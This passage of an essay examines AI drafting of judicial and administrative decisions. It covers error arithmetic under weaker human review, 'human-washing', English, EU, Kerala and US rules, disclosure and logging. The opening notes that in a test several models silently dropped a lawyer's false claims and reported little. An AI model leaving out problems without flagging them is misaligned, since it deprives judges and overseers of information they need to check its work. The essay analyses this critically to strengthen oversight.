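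In a real court, if a tool left a lawyer's false claim out of its draft without flagging it, the draft would be correct, but the judge wouldn't learn that the lawyer's other claims need checking. An instruction to report errors is easy to add, and the test suggests that it helps, although several of the models still reported little.

### How many errors survive

Better drafts can lead to worse decisions if people check them less. An invented calculation shows how. Suppose that staff drafters write 100 decisions, that ten contain an error, and that the signing official does a file review which catches 80% of errors. The number that survive is

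errors in the drafts × (1 − share caught) = 10 × (1 − 0.8) = 2.

The office then switches to a more accurate AI tool, and only six drafts contain an error. Because the drafts look good, the official starts to read them without opening the files and catches 30% of the errors. That leaves 6 × (1 − 0.3) = 4.2 errors in the signed decisions, more than double the earlier number, even though the drafts contain 40% fewer errors.

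| Who drafts, and how the official checks | Drafts with an error | Share caught | Errors signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, file review | 10 | 80% | 2.0 |
| AI, draft-only review | 6 | 30% | 4.2 |
| AI, file review | 6 | 80% | 1.2 |
| Staff, draft-only review | 10 | 30% | 7.0 |

Defenders of AI drafting have a strong reply in the last row. In an office where officials already sign without opening the file, the tool reduces signed errors from 7 to 4.2. The Los Angeles debt cases suggest that such offices exist, since the court's reviewers had let through all six requests in the random sample that should have failed. The harm in the calculation comes from officials checking less carefully, so its size depends on how carefully they checked before.

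Several other changes would reverse the result. If file review of staff drafts catches less than 58% of errors, more than 4.2 of the original ten survive and the AI arrangement is better. The AI arrangement is also better if the tool produces fewer than 2.9 errors per 100 drafts, even with the weaker draft-only review. A current model might do that on routine decisions. With six errors, draft-only review would have to catch more than two-thirds of them, which is unlikely for omissions. The office could also keep doing file review on some of the AI drafts. It would need to review about 73% of them, chosen at random, to get back to two surviving errors, or fewer if it could tell which drafts were most likely to be wrong.

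The calculation treats all errors as equal, although a wrong date may be harmless and a missed receipt may lead to someone losing their home. It also assumes that draft-only review works equally well on human and AI drafts. AI drafts probably contain fewer of the contradictions that such a review catches, so the share of errors caught in them could be well below 30%. Finally, the calculation leaves out errors that reviewers introduce into correct drafts. The false alarms in the debt experiment show that this happens, and good AI advice may prevent some of it.

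An office could replace the invented numbers with real ones by having a second person review the full file for a random sample of signed decisions, before and after it introduces the tool. Counting only the errors in the AI's drafts would not show the tool's effect on signed decisions.

### Trust in a human signature

Public opinion is unlikely to force courts to make that comparison. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants rated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. A human made some of the decisions, an algorithm made others, and in the rest a human considered an algorithm's recommendation before making the final decision.

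Participants considered decisions by an algorithm less fair than decisions by a human. That gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even if the review was minimal. The effect differed between groups, with review closing the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

A court that reviews its AI drafts carefully can use the tools without losing the public's confidence. Litigants may also accept losing more easily if they think the procedure is fair. People may want a human in charge for reasons unrelated to error rates. Posner said of close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Voters can influence who becomes a judge and can criticise what the judge does.

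But the same finding means that a court gains little trust by checking more. If two courts use the same tool, and judges spend an hour on each file in one and two minutes on each draft in the other, both courts can truthfully say that a human judge makes every decision. If the public responds as the participants did, it will consider them about equally fair, and the second court will finish many more cases. Chen and colleagues call this risk "human-washing", in which nominal human oversight makes a flawed automated process look legitimate.

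The participants judged decisions described to them, and people might care more about scrutiny if the eviction or asylum claim were their own. They also rated recommendations, so the experiments do not show how people would react to learning that software had written a judge's reasons. Even so, official statements, including the Home Office's, often say only that a human decides. To get credit for careful review, a court would have to publish evidence that a careless court could not match, such as how many planted errors its judges catch.

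## Rules for judges and officials who use AI drafts

None of the main rules on AI drafting requires courts to publish evidence of this kind. All of them hold the signing official responsible for the text, as existing law already did. They differ in whether the official must also go back to the case file, tell the parties that AI was used, or keep a record of its use.

### England and Wales

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales last updated its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* in October 2025. The guidance covers judges, clerks, judicial assistants and other support staff. Its requirement that "Judges must always read the underlying documents" is stricter than most rules elsewhere. A judge who reads them may find, for example, a delivery receipt that an AI summary left out.

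The guidance says AI is useful for summarising, provided the judge makes sure the summary is accurate. It advises against using AI to research unfamiliar law or to analyse a legal problem. It warns against analysis on the grounds that public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning", but GPT-5's results in Posner and Saran's car accident case showed that this is out of date. A rule based on the weaknesses of current models loses its basis when the models improve. The duty to read the documents will last longer, because it concerns what the judge knows about the case.

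Judges do not usually have to tell the parties how they prepared a judgment, and the guidance requires no record of AI use. It does say that judges should discuss AI with any staff who use it.

A second document, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), followed on 9 October 2026 and covers how the judiciary will choose and supervise AI tools. The responsible judge must have "reviewed, verified and approved" every AI output used in judicial work, according to *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026). Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have no web access. AI may not decide an outcome or replace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*. A steering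 group under the lead judge for AI must assess each new product or use before it goes ahead.

Verifying a summary does not reveal omissions, but the position statement complements the 2025 guidance, so judges must still read the documents too.

That duty will matter in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes. In June 2026 the Ministry of Justice announced that judges there would test AI assistants (Scottish Legal News, *Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*). The tools would summarise documents, research precedents, manage files and identify cases ready for trial. The ministry promised "highly controlled" testing and no role for AI in judges' decisions. Andrew Thomas of the Criminal Bar Association responded by asking for clear guidance on safe use.

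Ministers think the assistants could save thousands of hours of preparation. If judges still read all the underlying documents, most of those hours will have to come from research, file management and writing. It is also unclear whether the 23 minutes that the Home Office says its asylum summaries save come from officials reading less of the underlying material. The Ministry of Justice could find out whether Crown Court judges read less by recording which documents they open with and without the assistant.

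### What the AI did in *Evans v HMRC*

In August 2025 a tax judge, Christopher McNall, ended a decision with a short section that began "I have used AI in the production of this decision." Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* describes it as apparently the first published British decision of its kind. The First-tier Tribunal case, *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), involved eleven appeals over offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake. McNall was deciding only which documents HMRC, the tax authority, must hand over before the main dispute. He ordered HMRC to search again for some and refused the taxpayers' request for its internal papers.

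McNall used AI mainly to summarise the documents. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate and did no legal research with the tool. He presumably used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which, by his account, judges were instructed to use through their secure court accounts under the guidance then in force. He wrote that the weighing of the arguments and the terms of the order were "entirely mine", so the headline in Irish Legal News slightly overstates the AI's role. Some of the AI's sentences may have survived in the paragraphs that set out each side's position, but he does not identify any in the decision.

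He gave several reasons for thinking this proper. Both sides had put their whole case in writing and agreed to do without a hearing. He heard no evidence and did not have to decide whether anyone was honest. The head of the tribunals had also urged judges in 2024 to make "full use" of tools that speed up decisions. A higher tribunal had endorsed this in *Medpro*, on the principle that a fair reading of the decision must show the judge's independent judgment.

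It was a sensible case to start with because the five written submissions were few enough for a judge to read in full. McNall stated that he had considered them and their enclosures. But his point about evidence slightly understates what a bad summary could have done. He doubted HMRC's search partly because the taxpayers held eight documents from 2002 that were missing from its list. A summary could have omitted those documents without containing a false sentence, and if McNall had not read the submissions himself, the taxpayers might have lost part of the order.

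The *Medpro* principle, like the approach of Chubut's high court, treats the text of the decision as evidence of the judge's thinking, but a language model can write text that passes this test. McNall's disclosure gives the parties a further check, because they know that software summarised their submissions and can compare his account of each argument with what they wrote. They did not get the summaries themselves. They had 56 days to seek permission to appeal.

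### Which court tools the EU counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act allows courts to use AI but places some of their tools in a high-risk category, with duties for those who make and use them. The category covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. A tool of this type can still escape the duties if it only:

- performs a narrow procedural task,
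- improves work that a person has already finished,
- detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it, or
- prepares for an assessment that a person will make.

A tool that profiles people cannot use these exceptions.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) interpret the categories to mean that a supplier cannot take a tool out of the high-risk group just by requiring a person to approve its output. The Home Office, by contrast, usually answers critics of its asylum tools by saying that people make the decisions. The table applies the draft guidelines' examples to the kinds of tool that courts use.

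| Tool | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a chronology or finds passages in the evidence | No | It organises material without drawing conclusions from it |
| Summarises a hearing by selecting the key arguments | Possibly | It may affect what the judge considers relevant |
| Searches case law by keyword | No | It works as a search engine |
| Picks precedents from the facts and suggests how they apply | Yes | It helps to apply the law to the case |
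| Drafts the reasons or the ruling | Yes | It interprets facts and law and applies one to the other |
| Corrects the style of a judge's own draft | No | It improves finished human work |
| Lists facts in the file that a judge's draft does not address | No, if it suggests no answers | It improves finished human work |

A tool that drafts decisions is clearly high-risk, even if it fills in templates for small claims. A system like Shenzhen's, which writes the reasons after the judge has chosen the outcome, would probably be high-risk too, because the reasons do not exist until the software writes them.

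Whether a *precedent ranker* falls within the category depends on what it works from. It does if the judge in the tenant's case gives it the facts and asks which rulings apply, but not if the judge types "eviction notice" into a database. Judges in Pakistan used JudgeGPT in both ways. However, the Act classifies a tool by the purpose its provider gave it, so a judge who types a whole dispute into a simple search tool does not change the tool's category.

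A *summariser* is the hardest tool to classify. The Commission's draft leaves a chronology outside the high-risk category because the tool only organises events. But a person or the tool still has to choose which events to include, and a chronology that stops before 20 March can cause the tenant to lose her appeal. A summary that selects the main arguments may be high-risk, while a tool that only extracts facts may fall outside the category as preparatory work. The two are hard to distinguish, and suppliers have a reason to describe their products as organisers.

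Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, preparatory functions stay exempt only if they are genuinely separable and do not feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. The Commission would assess linked tools as one system when their joint output materially influences a decision, so a court could not avoid the rules by splitting a system like Shenzhen's into an indexer, an issue-spotter and a drafter.

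The last row of the table is good for oversight. Software that compares a judge's finished draft with the file comes with the fewest duties, and it is the kind most likely to find a missing receipt or the surgeon's note that Insight could not detect. But anything it missed would also go unreported, and a judge may take a short list of gaps as proof that there are no others.

The Act lists tools for agency officials separately. One entry covers tools that help examine asylum, visa and residence applications, and another covers tools that assess whether people qualify for essential public benefits. Britain is outside the EU, so neither applies to the Home Office. An EU country using the same asylum summariser would have to ask whether it materially influences decisions, and the shopkeeper's lost date, "October 2022", suggests that it could.

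### What the high-risk label requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a tool's output. Providers must design a high-risk tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of this bias, and disregard or override the output. Courts and agencies must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

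Awareness is a modest goal, and Dominguez Braswell doubts that it is enough. Article 14 also does not require anyone to open the case file. A tool could meet the duty with a clear warning and a button for rejecting the draft. It could also meet the duty by hiding the draft until the judge has entered a provisional view, which would reduce anchoring more.

The Act requires more record-keeping and disclosure than the English guidance does. High-risk tools must log events automatically, and the organisation using them must generally keep those logs for at least six months. It must also tell individuals when it uses such a tool to help make decisions about them. Six months is short for a court because appeals can take longer. Richeri signed his judgment in June 2025 and Chubut's high court ruled on it in March 2026, so a log deleted after six months would have been available to the first appeal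 court but not to the high court.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards that suppliers need were late. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* shows that the rules for these tools now apply from 2 December 2027. Until then, a European judge's duties come mostly from national law, professional rules and data protection law.

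### When a draft becomes an automated decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, for example where a law authorises such decisions with suitable safeguards. A December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice makes it less certain that a decision falls outside the article just because a person signed it.

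SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The EU Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, only the lender would owe the applicant an explanation, and it would not have the information to give one.

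The same gap can arise with an AI draft. The caseworker who signs it may be unable to explain why the software left out a fact, and the supplier may reply that the caseworker made the decision. On that reasoning, a benefits refusal that an official adopts almost unread could count as automated. But SCHUFA calculated a probability and did not write reasons, and no Court ruling has clearly extended the case to drafts. The argument is also weaker against judges than against agencies, because data protection authorities may not supervise courts acting judicially and a separate directive governs criminal cases.

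Strong reliance would also be difficult to prove. Suppose a tool drafts 100 benefit decisions and gets 95 right. An official who checks every file and corrects all five errors signs 95 drafts unchanged, while one who opens no files signs all 100 unchanged. Agreement rates alone would barely distinguish the two, but planting a few errors in the drafts would show which official checks them.

### Kerala and the US federal courts

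In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, a state in southern India, issued an AI policy for its trial courts that is among the strictest anywhere. Judges may never use AI to reach findings, grant remedies or arrive at an order or judgment. They may use only approved tools and must verify every result, including legal citations. Those who break the rules face disciplinary action. Courts must record each use in detail, including which tool was used and how a person checked its output. The policy permits supervised AI for administrative work such as scheduling.

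The record of checking is the most original part. A judge who has to write "compared each date with the landlord's statement" must either make the comparison or put a false statement in an official record. But people tire of forms, and after a few months many entries may read "verified by the judge", which would reveal no more than the signature does.

The US federal judiciary took a looser approach in interim guidance that it issued the same month. Robert Conrad, then the director of the courts' administrative office, described the guidance to Senator Grassley that October. It permits judges and staff to use and experiment with AI, but cautions them against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases. Under it, users should independently verify AI output, remain accountable for it, and consider whether to disclose their use of AI. Individual courts can make their own policies,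 which explains why the judges in Jaitley and colleagues' survey had such different ones.

State courts can set firmer rules. Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff* describes a policy that binds every judge and employee in New York's court system, covers almost any court device or court work, and restricts which AI models they may use.

| Rule | Must the official return to the file? | Must the parties be told? | Must there be a record? |
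|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 2025 guidance | Yes, judges must read the underlying documents | Not generally | No |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk tools | No, but overseers must be able to reject the output | Yes, if the decision concerns an individual | Yes, automatic logs |
| Kerala, 2025 policy | To verify what the AI produced | No | Yes, including how someone checked |
| US federal courts, 2025 interim guidance | To verify what the AI produced | Users should consider it | No general duty described |

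England has the best rule on reading, but outsiders cannot check whether judges follow it. The EU and Kerala rules would produce evidence of AI use but do not require anyone to read the whole file. Brazil's Resolution 615 combines an internal record with optional disclosure. Chubut's directives require review but no note in the judgment. A court could adopt both England's duty to read and Kerala's record, since they do not conflict.

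### Telling the parties

The best argument for disclosure is that the losing party knows the case well and has a strong reason to look for errors. If the tenant were told that AI had summarised her evidence, she would know where to look. If the judge also sent her the summary before deciding, she could point out the missing receipt in a single sentence. This would take time and give both sides another document to argue about, but it would be much less of a burden than an appeal.

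Courts increasingly expect witnesses, experts and parties to disclose their use of AI. England's Civil Justice Council has recommended that witnesses and experts declare any AI they use to prepare their statements and reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). Canada's Federal Court requires parties to declare AI-generated content, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*, though several other Canadian courts only urge caution. Witnesses can be treated differently because their statements are supposed to come from their own memory, but that does not explain why a party should disclose an AI-written argument while the judge may keep an AI-written answer to it private.

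Where officials have no duty to disclose their use of AI, finding out whether they used it can take years. Elsbury suspected that HMRC was using AI to write letters rejecting claims for research tax credits, because the letters had a uniform style and recurring patterns. In December 2023 he filed a freedom of information request. HMRC refused to confirm or deny using AI, arguing that an answer could help fraudsters, and the information regulator supported HMRC. In August 2025, *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims* (Craggs, 2025) reported that a tribunal had ruled for Elsbury because the public interest in transparency outweighed HMRC's concern about fraud. After about 20 months, he had won the right to be told whether HMRC had used AI, but nothing that would reverse a rejection.

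Judges have serious arguments against a broad duty to disclose AI use. They do not list the books they consulted or the paragraphs a clerk drafted, and the 1941 *Morgan* ruling protects their deliberations for good reason. AI is now built into legal databases and word processors, so a broad duty would put the same label on nearly every judgment, and readers would soon ignore it. A label can also attract unfair suspicion, as Wingate's admission did on appeal. If disclosure brings appeals and bad press while silence brings neither, only careful judges will disclose.

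A United Nations expert on judicial independence, quoted in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*, reports that judges are concerned AI could undermine public trust through errors and bias. Yet Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that courts may lose less trust than they fear if they disclose AI use along with human review.

These objections apply mostly to vague labels. McNall avoids them in his note by naming the task, the limits he set and the checks he made, all in less than a page. A workable disclosure duty would cover AI that read the case file or wrote any of the reasons, but not AI used for spelling or routine searches. It should also require judges to state whether they had decided before seeing the AI's text. The parties could not verify the answer, but having to give it would at least make judges think about the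 question.

### Keeping a record

A record of AI use can show things that a note in the judgment cannot, because it can contain the judge's instructions and the AI's answers. An appeal court could use it to check whether the judge asked the AI to shorten a paragraph or to decide who should win the case. Courts could also compare many records to find tools that repeatedly omit the same type of evidence.

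The strongest objection to logging everything judges type into an AI drafting tool is that it threatens judicial independence. The log would include half-formed thoughts, and the administrators who run the system may also influence judges' postings and workloads. Judges who know that someone is watching may stop asking the tool for the best argument against their own view, which is one of its most useful functions. The risk is greater in politically sensitive cases, especially where the government controls the courts' computers.

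Sealing the log would address much of this concern. The court would store it automatically and keep it until all appeals were over. Only appeal judges or a disciplinary body could open it, and only if a party pointed to a specific sign of trouble, such as an invented witness or a chatbot's remark. Payalef could have met that test, but the baker with the standard refusal could not, because nothing in her letter is false. Agencies would therefore also need to check random logs against files. Official logs would still not include anything a judge typed into a private account.

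### Banning AI drafts

Supporters of a ban on AI drafts can point out that nobody has yet measured how well judges catch errors in them, so officials can't give informed assurances that this check works. Liu's experiment suggests that writing reasons before deciding reduces bias, and a ban protects that benefit for judges who write for themselves. A ban is also easy to understand, unlike a duty to "verify".

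A ban on AI drafts also has harms, which fall mostly on litigants. A court with two clerks for each judge can do without AI drafts fairly easily. In Pakistan's trial courts, where judges have no clerks, the alternative to a quick, imperfect ruling may be no ruling for years. In guidance published by Federal Judicial Affairs Canada, a Canadian committee on court operations warns that rejecting every use of AI without deeper analysis denies courts improvements that could benefit court users.

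Bans are also hard to enforce. Neals's rule did not stop his intern, and some Home Office staff also used chatbots improperly. Detection depends mostly on luck, as the leftover line in Esquel showed, and people who break a ban have good reason to hide their prompts. AI drafting can therefore continue in a court that bans it, without any record.

Kerala's policy is better than a total ban in this respect, because it gives judges approved tools and a way to report how they use them. It also rightly prohibits the use of AI to make findings. But a judge who read only an approved tool's summary of the tenant's file could write the whole judgment personally and still not know about the receipt on page 61. To prevent that, the policy would need the English rule that judges must read the documents.
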